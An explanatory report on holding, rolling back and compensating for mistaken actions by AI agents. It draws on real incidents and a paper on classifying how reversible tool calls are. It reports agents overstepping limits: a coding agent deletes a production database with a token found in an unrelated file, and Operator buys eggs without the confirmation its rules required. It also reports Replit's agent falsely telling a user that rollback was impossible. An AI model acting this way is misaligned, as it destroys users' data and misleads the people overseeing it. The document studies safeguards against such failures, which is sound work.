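# Escrow and rollback for actions taken by AI agents

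## Holding, reversing and compensating: the basic ideas

An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a user (a person or firm) by acting on other systems. It can send payments, edit databases, publish text and change settings. Most work on agent safety tries to prevent bad actions through training, limited permissions or requests for confirmation. Some mistakes still get through, and two fallback controls exist for them. A hold delays an action's final effect so that someone can still stop it. A rollback returns a system to its state before the action. Banks, stock exchanges and database engineers used both long before AI agents existed. Agents make these controls more pressing because an agent can act while its user is asleep or away from the screen, and a mistake may go unnoticed for hours.

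### One payment, from order to finality

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave the agent Lobstar Wilde an account on X and a cryptocurrency wallet holding about $50,000. These were entrusted funds, meaning the user's own money that an agent must control to do its job. Strangers soon launched a token in the agent's name and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sent it to people who begged in replies to its posts.

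Pash, writing as pashpashpash, described the rest in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent crashed because a tool name was longer than 200 characters, and Pash had to start a new session. The agent read its old transcripts and resumed its habits, but it had never written the 5% allocation to a file, so it no longer had any record of it. A stranger then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 of tokens, checked its balance and found 52 million tokens. It mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent all of it. Pash valued the tokens at roughly $450,000, while SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* put their value at $441,000 when they were transferred.

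The transfer ran on the Solana blockchain, which at the time took about 12.8 seconds to make a transaction final, according to Chainstack's *Solana Alpenglow consensus*; an upgrade in October 2026 made this step near-instant. A sender cannot cancel during those seconds, so any detection delay, the time between an action and someone noticing it was wrong, was too long. Pash learned of the mistake only when people began tagging the account and calling Pash's phone.

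The recipient sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, a poor price, probably because there were few buyers for so many tokens. Before the sale, a willing recipient could have restored the wallet by sending the same tokens back. After it, returning all the proceeds would have recovered only about 9% of the tokens' value at transfer. The share of a lost or disputed amount that comes back is called the recovery rate. The wallet rose above $300,000 within days, and Pash describes the loss as returning through the attention it created. But that money was new income from fees on other people's trades, and no part of the transfer was returned.

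Finality is the point after which nobody can revoke a transaction under the rules of its system. Financial regulators treat it as a matter of law as much as of technology. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012), written for the institutions that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, define final settlement as an "irrevocable and unconditional" transfer and call it a legally defined moment. They also require a cut-off after which a participant may not withdraw an unsettled instruction, so the power to cancel can end before the money moves. The review window is the period in which someone can still stop or reverse a held or recent action. A mistake can be caught only if the detection delay is shorter than this window, and Lobstar Wilde's sender had no window.

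### Compensating controls and compensating actions

A spending cap or a request for confirmation would probably have stopped the transfer, and most users would rather prevent a mistake than fix it afterwards. But preventive safeguards also fail. In *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025), Geoffrey Fowler described asking OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31.43, although OpenAI's rules required it to ask before any purchase. OpenAI said the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

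Auditors use the term "compensating control" for a safeguard that replaces a preferred one that an organisation cannot apply. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which sets security rules for firms that handle card data, allows such a substitute only if a legitimate and documented technical or business constraint keeps the firm from meeting a requirement as written. The substitute must meet the "intent and rigor" of the original requirement, give a similar level of defence, go beyond what the standard already requires of the firm, and address the extra risk created by not meeting the requirement as written. An assessor examines the substitute again at every annual assessment.

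Two of the standard's examples show what can count as compensation. A firm that sends administrators' passwords unencrypted cannot count its lockout rules and complex passwords, because neither stops an eavesdropper from reading a password in transit. A firm waiting for a vendor's security update may be able to compensate by isolating the vulnerable part of its network, restricting which devices can reach it and monitoring all traffic to it.

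The test is demanding for agents too. A one-hour hold on payments fails it if nobody reviews the payments during that hour, because the delay alone doesn't stop a bad payment. The constraint must also be real. In the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach*, Lauren Holloway, the council's director of data security standards, reserves compensating controls for organisations that cannot meet a requirement, not those that would prefer to meet it another way. Staff finding confirmations tiresome would not be a good enough reason for a company to switch them off.

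Holloway also explains that a compensating control cannot make up for a task that someone failed to do in the past. A firm sets up the control beforehand. A compensating action, despite the similar name, comes after another action and offsets it without erasing it. Examples include a refund or a published correction.

The idea of compensating for an action comes from database research. Long transactions tie up a database and delay shorter ones, so *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga. The database system guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions run to amend the part already done. Suppose one step books an airline seat and a later step fails. The compensating step cancels the booking by adjusting the current seat count. It cannot restore the old count, because other customers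 may have booked in the meantime. The database ends up in an acceptable state, which may be one it was never in before.

Ordinary database recovery deals with transactions that stop partway or violate a rule. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) addresses a harder case, the transaction "committed erroneously". Such a transaction breaks none of the system's rules, and people discover only later, from outside facts, that it should not have gone through. Most mistakes by agents are of this kind. Lobstar Wilde's transfer, for example, came from the right wallet with a valid signature, and no Solana rule barred it.

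### Hold, rollback, compensating action, reimbursement

A hold delays an action before it takes effect. The agent prepares a payment, an email or a deletion, and the surrounding system stores it as a staged effect, an external action that is ready but not yet released. The system releases it when a condition is met or a period ends. A hold can be called escrow when a third party or a contract keeps the staged effect. If Pash's wallet had held every transfer above $1,000 for an hour, Pash could have cancelled this one without anyone's consent, but the hold would also have delayed correct transfers above the limit.

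A hold can also keep people from noticing an error. Pash heard about the error from strangers who had seen a public transfer, and Fowler from a card app that reported a completed charge. A staged effect produces no such signs, so the system holding it needs to notify a reviewer.

A rollback reverses an action after it has taken effect. It requires a record of the earlier state and control over the system that changed. In soft delete, a common form of rollback, the system marks data as deleted but keeps it recoverable for a set period. Rolling back a whole database is cruder. If a company restores a copy it made at noon, it erases the agent's mistake but also every correct order that came in after noon.

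A compensating action leaves the original action on record and adds a new one to offset it. Once a blockchain transfer is final, this is normally the only remedy left, and it takes the form of a new transfer from the recipient back to the sender. The sender therefore needs the recipient's goodwill or some power over the recipient, and may have neither.

With plain reimbursement, the wrong transaction stands and an outside party pays the user. American Express has committed to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce*. Users of other cards are likely to get less protection, because banks will generally treat the purchase as authorised by the customer, as Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* explains. Reimbursement can make the user whole, but it shifts the loss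 to another party without reducing it.

### Restorable, compensable and irreversible actions

Which of these remedies can work depends on the action. *Revisable by Design*, a theoretical paper on agents that must change course partway through a task, offers definitions precise enough to use. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's situation at time *t* into a pair (*E*ₜ, *W*ₜ). *E*ₜ is what the agent has in its context, and *W*ₜ is the state of the outside world. An action *a* is reversible if some inverse *a*⁻¹ exists such that exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id, meaning that the action followed by its inverse has the same result as doing nothing. It is compensable if no exact inverse exists but some further action leaves the world in an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive. In everyday terms:

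- **Restorable:** someone can put the prior state back. A photo in a phone's "recently deleted" folder returns unchanged until the folder empties.
- **Compensable:** the prior state is gone, but someone can offset the loss at a bounded cost. Fowler's eggs arrived at the door. A refund of $31.43 would offset the charge, although the courier has still made the trip.
- **Irreversible:** neither is possible. If an agent emails a colleague about a friend's illness, deleting the message does not make the colleague forget it.

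An action can move down this list as time passes. The Lobstar tokens could be restored, with the recipient's help, for about fifteen minutes, and after that the most anyone could hope for was partial repayment. *POLAR* (2026), a method for checking an agent's tool calls before they run, accounts for this in its scoring. An action with an exact inverse receives full weight, *w*. An action that is reversible only within some bound receives *w* while the bound holds and zero afterwards. Compensation receives *w*(1 − *w*_loss), so a refund that leaves part of the loss in place counts for less than a true reversal. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a shared vocabulary of reversibility classes and a registry of records that a program uses to classify each tool call by fixed rules, without using a model. All of these schemes still require judgement about when a cost becomes prohibitive, and a large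 firm and a private user may well judge this differently.

*Revisable by Design* treats the agent's own context as always reversible, since its later part can be cut off. This is true, but rolling back the context does not guarantee safety. Pash's restart cleared the agent's context but left the wallet unchanged, and that mismatch caused the payment.

### How long a hold should last

A longer hold catches more errors and delays more correct actions. A simple model sets one cost against the other:

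expected cost per action = *pL*(1 − *dF*(*W*)) + *cW*

Here *p* is the probability that an action is wrong, and *L* is the loss if it is. *W* is the length of the window in hours, and *c* is the cost of each hour's wait. *F*(*W*) is the share of detection delays that last at most *W* hours, and *d* is the share of errors that a reviewer would ever notice. The model assumes that an error caught inside the window causes no loss.

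In an invented example, 0.2% of an agent's payments are wrong, each wrong payment loses $500, and a reviewer would eventually notice 90% of these errors. Detection delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 8 hours, so *F*(*W*) = 1 − e^(−*W*/8). Waiting costs one cent an hour.

| Window | Expected loss remaining | Cost of waiting | Total per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | $0.00 | $1.00 |
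| 1 hour | $0.89 | $0.01 | $0.90 |
| 8 hours | $0.43 | $0.08 | $0.51 |
| 19.4 hours | $0.18 | $0.19 | $0.37 |
| 72 hours | $0.10 | $0.72 | $0.82 |

The best window is the one at which another hour of waiting costs as much as it saves. With a mean delay of *m* hours, that gives *W* = *m* ln(*pLd*/*mc*), or about 19.4 hours in the example. A hold saves money fastest at the start, at a rate of *pLd*/*m*, which is $0.1125 an hour here. If waiting costs more than that, a hold of any length loses money.

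Faster detection helps more than a longer window. With a mean detection delay of one hour, the best window shrinks to 4.5 hours and the total cost falls to about $0.16. With a mean delay of 48 hours, the best window is about 30 hours and the cost is still $0.88, hardly better than with no hold. A tenfold larger loss, $5,000 instead of $500, lengthens the best window by only 18.4 hours, to just under 38 hours.

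The assumption that a caught error costs nothing is reasonable for a hold, because the money has not left, but it is often wrong for a rollback or a refund. If catching the error recovers only a fraction *r* of the loss, *d* becomes *dr*. At *r* = 0.5, the best window in the example drops to about 13.8 hours and the cost rises to $0.77.

Detection delays and *L* are also simplified here. Real detection delays tend to bunch. For example, if a user finds errors only on a monthly statement, a three-day window catches almost none of them. *L* is not always fixed either. The tokens that Lobstar Wilde gave away were worth about $441,000 on transfer, fetched about $40,000, and would have been worth almost $550,000 when SolanaFloor wrote its account.

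The cheapest window may also fail the auditors' test. A 19.4-hour hold removes 82% of the expected loss, and no window can remove more than 90%, because a reviewer never notices a tenth of the errors. If the safeguard that the hold replaces would have stopped nearly every wrong payment, an assessor could fairly deny that the hold provides a similar level of defence. That answer would change only if the reviewer caught more of the errors, because a longer hold would still let that tenth through.

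### Rollback as shared infrastructure

The model adds up everyone's costs, but in practice the user bears the loss from a wrong payment, while the other party often bears much of the cost of waiting. If a merchant loses ten cents for every hour in which an order could still be cancelled, on top of the user's one cent, the best window falls from 19.4 hours to about eleven minutes. In financial markets, waiting creates risk. The Reserve Bank of Australia warns that delaying final settlement until the next business day puts credit and liquidity pressure on participants.

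This conflict recurs throughout the best-known proposal for undoing agents' actions, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The paper covers shared systems outside the agents that could shape what agents do to the world, as traffic lights shape driving regardless of the driver's skill. One of these systems is rollback infrastructure, which consists of mechanisms that void or undo an action and interfaces through which people can carry out or request a reversal.

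Rollback has three proposed uses. A user could undo what an agent did after it malfunctioned or an attacker took control of it. The administrators of a messaging channel for agents could withdraw a malicious message that spreads from agent to agent. And two users could let their agents trade on the condition that the deal is reversed if an independent third party finds that one agent manipulated the other. Banks already void fraudulent payments and social media companies take down posts, so part of the task is to make existing systems easier to access and able to handle many more requests.

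Chan and colleagues expect resistance from those who would have to reverse agents' actions. An online merchant will struggle to predict demand if the share of orders reversed varies widely, and someone has to pay to review each request. Where the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, they suggest that governments could intervene, as the US federal government did when it gave consumers the legal right to dispute fraudulent credit card charges. They also worry about moral hazard, since developers and users may take less care once reversal is easy.

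Elsewhere they argue that rollbacks are useful immediately, even if few others adopt them. This is convincing for a company's own records, where one organisation controls both the agent and the data. It is much less convincing for payments, where someone else holds the money, and the merchants' resistance they describe is a reason to doubt it.

They concede that nobody can undo physical harm caused by an agent that operates a robot. For such actions they recommend prevention, or another remedy such as compensation. Their paper is a research agenda and contains no trial of a rollback system, so it gives no recovery rates. A later survey, *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), covered 435 works on agents that keep information from one session to the next. It found that researchers had put more effort into storing and retrieving that information than into governing or recovering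 it.

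## The PocketOS database deletion and the 48-hour recovery period

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers depended on. Rollback should be easiest when a company wants its own records back, but these were on the servers of Railway, a cloud hosting company, and PocketOS needed Railway's help to recover them. That took about two days. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but the agent had deleted the database by a different route.

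### The deletion

The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April. PocketOS's founder published an account on X the next day. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, the disk storage that holds a database's files.

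The agent needed a token for this, a string of characters that lets a program give Railway commands without logging in. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it also let the holder delete volumes. The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to control the service. The request deleted the volume and its attached backups in nine seconds.

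When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's ID. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model composes such explanations afterwards. But it is consistent with the deletion request, which contained a volume ID and did not mention an environment.

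Crane noticed the deletion quickly and wrote to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes, so even a one-hour review window would have given him time to stop it. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them.

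### What Crane and Railway say about the recovery

Railway restored the data on Sunday, 26 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both Crane and Cooper as saying that Railway did so within 30 minutes. But Cooper counted from when he connected with Crane, which leaves out most of the outage. According to Crane, more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible.

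Crane suspected that the answer was no, or that Railway had no means of recovery and was hurrying to build one. The first guess was wrong, and Railway's account contradicts the second. Crane later said that Cooper stepped in "the moment he found out", but this is hard to reconcile with Crane's first post, which quotes Cooper as having already replied that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible".

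Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who works in developer relations at Railway, published the company's fullest account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on 28 April. He explains that the old API route also deleted records linked to the volume, so the backups looked unavailable in Railway's interface. This may have misled support staff as well as Crane, but Abdelwahab does not say so and gives no other reason for the wait.

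The two sides also describe the backups differently. Crane wrote that Railway stores a volume's backups inside the volume, so one deletion removes both, and that the newest copy PocketOS could recover was three months old. Railway says it also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, whether or not the customer has set up backups. Cooper mentioned both kinds without saying which was used to restore PocketOS's data. Abdelwahab says PocketOS has all its data again, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) calls the recovery "apparently" full.

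Crane's complaint about the ordinary backups still applies. Railway's documentation page *Backups* describes them as incremental and copy-on-write. Each backup stores only the data that differs from the volume and from other backups, and shares the rest. This saves space, but a backup that shares storage with the original can be lost along with it. In December 2026 the page still had the warning Crane quoted, "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." These backups are useful when a bad update corrupts a table, but they give much less protection against an agent that deletes the whole volume.

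The argument over the token is harder to settle. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, including tokens tied to a single project and environment, and says that Crane's had the broadest access. A token limited to staging would probably have protected production. But Crane wanted a token only for editing domains, and none of the three types Abdelwahab lists is limited to one kind of operation. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious.

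Whatever the exact recovery rate, it doesn't include the days of emergency work that PocketOS and its customers did by hand over the weekend. Any bookings they entered after the deletion would also be missing from the restored copy unless someone added them.

### The same deletion by two routes

A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website (the "dashboard") had 48 hours to undo the deletion. But Abdelwahab confirms that until the week of the incident, an API deletion ran immediately, "with no way to undo it".

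Railway's support staff knew about this difference before PocketOS lost its data. On 13 April a customer's database would not start because two volumes were attached at the same location, and the customer deleted the wrong one through the API. In *Postgress volume lost*, the customer (antjanlaban, 2026) asked Railway for any surviving copy, even a low-level infrastructure snapshot. An employee replied that the API had deleted the volume permanently and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The employee added that the API documentation warned of this.

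Eleven days later an agent sent the same command for PocketOS, and this time Railway found a copy of the data. If Railway keeps disaster backups for every customer, one might have existed for antjanlaban too, but the employee did not offer it and the thread ends without a recovery. Leib reports that Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views. Publicity may well explain the different outcomes, although two cases are too few to prove it.

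### How the delayed delete works

Railway had described its recovery window in an earlier engineering post. The design in Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, relies on Temporal, a program that manages long-running background tasks and keeps a history of each one. A task can therefore wait for two days and survive a server restart in the meantime. A deletion from the dashboard goes through these steps:

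1. The server checks that the user has access to the environment. For a destructive change the user must be an administrator, and must also pass two-factor authentication if it is set up.
2. The system marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours ahead. The data stays on the disk.
3. It emails the administrators, who receive a link for restoring the volume.
4. The task waits until someone cancels or the 48 hours run out.
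5. If someone cancels, the system clears the deletion time and restores the volume. If nobody does, a second task detaches the volume from its services, tells the host machine to destroy the files and cleans up the remaining records.

This is a soft delete that delays only the destruction of the data. The volume becomes unavailable for normal use immediately, so the people who rely on it are likely to notice.

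If the waiting task fails, the system clears the deletion time, reports the error and leaves the data alone. But the code that starts the task deletes the volume immediately if a request does not ask for a delay, or lacks the user's name or the ID of the staged change. It would be safer to delay whenever information is missing. An API call made outside the dashboard might well lack a staged change, but Abdelwahab does not say whether PocketOS's deletion took this path. Cooper told ABC News only that the agent had called a "legacy endpoint" without the delay.

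After the incident, Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour recovery period and delayed the deletion of backups as well. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a support thread opened by sungkhum, Railway's staff confirmed that they had changed the command the agent used. On 5 May another customer, shawn-gay (2026), deleted the wrong database volume, and the reply in *Postgres DB Recovery* pointed to a restoration link that would work for 48 hours. The customer did not say how the deletion had happened, so the case does not directly test the new API rule. Still, three weeks earlier antjanlaban had asked about recovery and been told no outright.

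Crane had instead asked for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as an approval by text message. One reader on Hacker News had built APIs that answer a dangerous request with a list of what it would delete and a one-time code, which the caller must send back to go ahead. Others replied that an agent trying to finish its task would just send the code. The objection applies whenever the code goes to the agent itself. A delay works even if the agent confirms everything, as long as the agent cannot shorten it and a person notices in time.

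Railway has since added point-in-time recovery for MySQL databases, which its *Changelog #0308* (2026) announced as an early-access feature in September. This feature returns a database to a chosen moment, such as just before a bad command, whereas a daily backup might be almost a day old.

### How the window fails

Abdelwahab wrote after the change that "this issue can't happen moving forward". Immediate deletion through that command may now be impossible, but customers have still lost data, or nearly lost it, within the 48-hour recovery period.

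In July 2026 a Railway customer cleaning up old volumes deleted one that a development database was still using. According to *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (Anonymous, 2026), the command to attach the volume to a service reported success. Railway's list then showed the volume as attached and "Ready", with a deletion time underneath, but every attempt to open the files failed. Railway's automated reply explained that a volume is frozen during the recovery period and that the way to recover it is through the link emailed to administrators. The customer had already given up on the data, which was only for development.

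A case in August was more dangerous because the repair seemed to work. Someone had accidentally deleted a database service, recreated it and reattached the production volume, and the website was online again. But the volume was still due to be deleted, and egartei5 had to ask Railway to stop the deletion before 12 August, in *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*. The automated reply again pointed to the emailed link. A user who hadn't noticed the date could have lost a working database days after apparently restoring it.

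One advantage of relying on an emailed link is that an agent with only a token cannot open it. But recovery then depends on an administrator who still works at the company and reads the message in time.

Other users had the opposite problem and kept trying to delete a volume they had already deleted. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon had moved a database to another region and wanted to remove the leftover volume. Railway's command-line tool reported it deleted, but the volume stayed on the list, so meirelon tried again through the API and then by attaching it to new services. The first attempt had worked, but the success message did not mention the 48-hour recovery period. The dashboard did not show volumes without a service, so meirelon could not see or cancel the pending deletion there. After Railway explained this, meirelon suggested that the message read "queued for deletion"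 and estimated that this wording would have ended the search at the first attempt instead of the fifth.

The same thing happened to alfer-svg, who tried the API, the command line and the dashboard before asking Railway's staff to remove the volume (*Detached volume cannot be deleted*, 2026). The same project contained a live production volume with a very similar name, so each needless attempt risked deleting the wrong one. A coding agent that checks its work by listing the volumes would have the same reason to try again, and could repeat the attempt much faster.

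A simpler weakness is that the 48-hour recovery period can run out over a weekend. A volume deleted at 5 p.m. on Friday is gone at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. NetApp's data storage systems keep some kinds of deleted volumes for at least 12 hours by default, a minimum too short to last from the end of one working day to the start of the next.

### What retention costs

Storage is cheap. The leftover volume that meirelon could not delete held about 116 megabytes and cost around $0.02 a month. At that rate, keeping 100 gigabytes for 48 hours costs a little over a dollar, which is trivial compared with losing a weekend of bookings.

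Keeping a longer backup history costs more. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days, and charges for the data unique to each backup. Replit, whose AI agent builds and runs software for users, charges for the history it stores for point-in-time recovery. That history grows as data changes, so a frequently updated database costs more to protect than a rarely updated one of the same size.

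Retained data can also block new deployments. In May 2026 an anonymous user on Railway's free plan deleted a service and could not reinstall it because the old volume still counted towards the plan's storage limit. The user asked in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* how to force the deletion and learned that users could not. Railway told alfer-svg in August that even its staff could not shorten the window. The fixed wait is annoying for someone who wants the data gone, but it is a large part of the protection, since an agent with a powerful token could otherwise skip it as easily as its user.

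Privacy law limits how long companies can keep deleted data recoverable. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased "without undue delay", and companies normally have a month to tell them what they have done. One Hacker News reader complained that companies had for years hidden data and marked it for later deletion when the reader wanted it gone. A 48-hour recovery window fits within that month, but an 89-day backup may still contain a person's record long after the company has removed it from the live database, and restoring the backup brings the record back. A company that relies on such backups needs a list of erasures to repeat after every restore.

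### Replit and a lost television season

Replit's best-known incident came in July 2025, nine months before PocketOS's, when its agent deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but that he recovered the data anyway. Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis said in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) that saved checkpoints had made the recovery possible and that the agent had "hallucinated" when it called restoration impossible.

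Lemkin and Crane both had reason to think their data was lost when it was recoverable. The agent that had caused the damage told Lemkin so, and Crane got no answer from the hosting company. A user who thinks the data is gone may start rebuilding it by hand or let the recovery window run out. Replit now has its agent search the company's documentation before answering, which should help but still leaves the user relying on the agent. An independent recovery page that lists the available copies would be more trustworthy. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

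No such copy turned up for the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, a reality competition that the channel TV4 had planned to premiere on 22 November 2026. In October the newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the finished season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* repeats the newspaper's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost.

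TV4 disputes the cause. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that the channel first said it knew nothing of an AI agent. Its programme director then denied that an agent had acted on its own and said the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. Finally, TV4 said its investigation had found that "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI, was responsible. These statements don't quite rule out that a person gave an agent a bad instruction, but they aren't evidence of it either, and the agent's role remains unproven.

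No one disputes that the backup failed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* notes that the raw footage survived, so the loss is compensable. Editors can cut the season again, but they would have to repeat months of work. TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027.

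## Testing whether an agent's actions can be undone

Crane, Lemkin and the Swedish producers found out what they could recover only after the data was gone. *Can You Undo It?*, a paper by Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi of Two Much Labs in Singapore dated 17 November 2026, describes a way to tell users this before an agent acts. It sorts the tools that agents call into five classes, and a program uses a tool's class to decide whether a person must approve a call.

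| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The actor can put the prior state back exactly | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask every time |
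| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or compensate for it | Never act without explicit approval |

R1 has three conditions. Someone must have saved the prior state in full, the actor must already have the authority to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives an example that fails the last condition, in which a company withdraws an offer after a supplier has already acted on it. For the same reason, Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate disclosure to outsiders in R4.

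PocketOS's deletion does not meet the condition about authority, because only Railway's staff could restore the data. That suggests R3, but the choice of class depends on what the labeller knows about the recovery options, and anyone who relied on Railway's earlier answer to antjanlaban would have chosen R4.

A call takes the class of its worst effect, and an unknown tool counts as R4. A rule can lower the class for a narrow form of a call, such as a preview of a file edit, but only if it identifies a form known to be safe. Starting with SELECT is not enough to show that a database query is safe, because although SELECT usually only reads data, the query can call functions that change it.

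### The registry and its labels

Waghmare and Sufi applied the scale to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and outside tools. They labelled 333 tools R0, meaning that they change nothing. Of the 203 tools that can change something, they labelled 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 (57%) R4, meaning irreversible. The share of agents' actions that are irreversible may differ, because agents may use some of these tools rarely.

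The labels are drafts that the authors wrote with AI help, and the only human check on them is weak. Sufi, a coauthor, reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving an AI's suggested ratings in batches. Only 75 ratings matched the draft labels; 67 were higher and six lower. The mismatches don't give an error rate for the registry, partly because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool. Weighting each class by its share of the registry raises the match rate to about 74%.

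Most of the disagreements are in the middle of the scale, the part that makes it more than a split between safe and dangerous. Sufi's ratings matched 58 of the 68 labels at the two ends, R0 and R4, but only 17 of the 80 in between. Of the 31 tools labelled restorable, Sufi left one in that class.

Some of this disagreement comes from an unclear boundary. If an agent moves a meeting and the calendar notifies the guests, all that matters under the draft rules is whether the meeting can be moved back. But a reviewer could reasonably count the guests as outsiders who have seen the change. People seem to find it easier to agree on what a tool does. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had three people independently label 120 tools by type of action, such as deleting or spending, and their agreement was high, at 0.88 on a scale where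 1 is perfect.

### Why existing tool labels cannot express "compensable"

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has its own labels, four yes-or-no hints that cover whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems (MCP maintainers, 2026). Any hint a developer leaves blank defaults to the worst case. The changelog for the protocol's July 2026 revision lists no changes to these hints.

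A label marking a plane ticket as compensable would have to include the cancellation tool, the fee and the deadline. "Destructive: yes" includes none of these, and the terms may differ from one ticket to the next. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a €1,500 budget overspends by booking a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. It can cancel the hotel, but the flight turns out to be non-refundable.

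When Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own classes, no combination of hints produced R2. Of the 13 R2 tools with usable hints, 11 were classed as R4 and two as R1. The translation disagreed with the draft label for 118 of 481 tools, and for 61 of those the disagreement changed whether a person would have to approve the call. The translation is their own and another would give different numbers, but any rule that derived R2 from the four hints would be a guess.

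Many developers don't fill in the hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found none on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Waghmare and Sufi found usable hints for 90% of the tools they selected, so their selection is probably better documented than most. Few programs act on the hints. In *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), Yao, Yang and colleagues examined 41 open-source agent programs and toolkits and found that marking a tool as destructive made no difference in 39 of them.

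*POLAR* instead searches for an inverse or compensating action just before each call, based on the current state of the system. This could distinguish a refundable ticket from a non-refundable one, if the system's data includes that information. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that the two methods could work together but have not tried it.

### Restoring a file without losing later work

Calling an action restorable means predicting that it can be undone, and Waghmare and Sufi tested several such predictions. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file, and in some versions a colleague then edited the same file. They tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit: restoring the whole saved file, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since, and using a three-way merge, which compares the saved, agent-edited and current versions and tries to remove only the agent's change.

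| Later edit by a colleague | Restore whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original returns | Original returns | Original returns |
| In a separate paragraph | Colleague's edit lost | Leaves file alone | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's edit lost | Leaves file alone | Leaves file alone |

Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight tests that included any, and each cell's result was the same in all four versions of the text. Leaving the file alone protects that work but also leaves the agent's mistake in place until a person fixes it. When the system could not save a copy before the edit, the call reverted to R4 and the edit did not go ahead.

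Git, the program most software teams use to track versions of their code, produced a less obvious failure. The authors had labelled saving a set of changes (a "commit") R1 because a command called a soft reset reverses it. This worked for an ordinary commit, but when the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset restored the files but not the markers showing that a merge was in progress. Someone who then committed the files again would create an ordinary commit, with no record that the two lines had been joined.

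A worse problem arose when a colleague added a commit after the agent's. An instruction to go back one step then removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's, though the colleague's file survived on disk.

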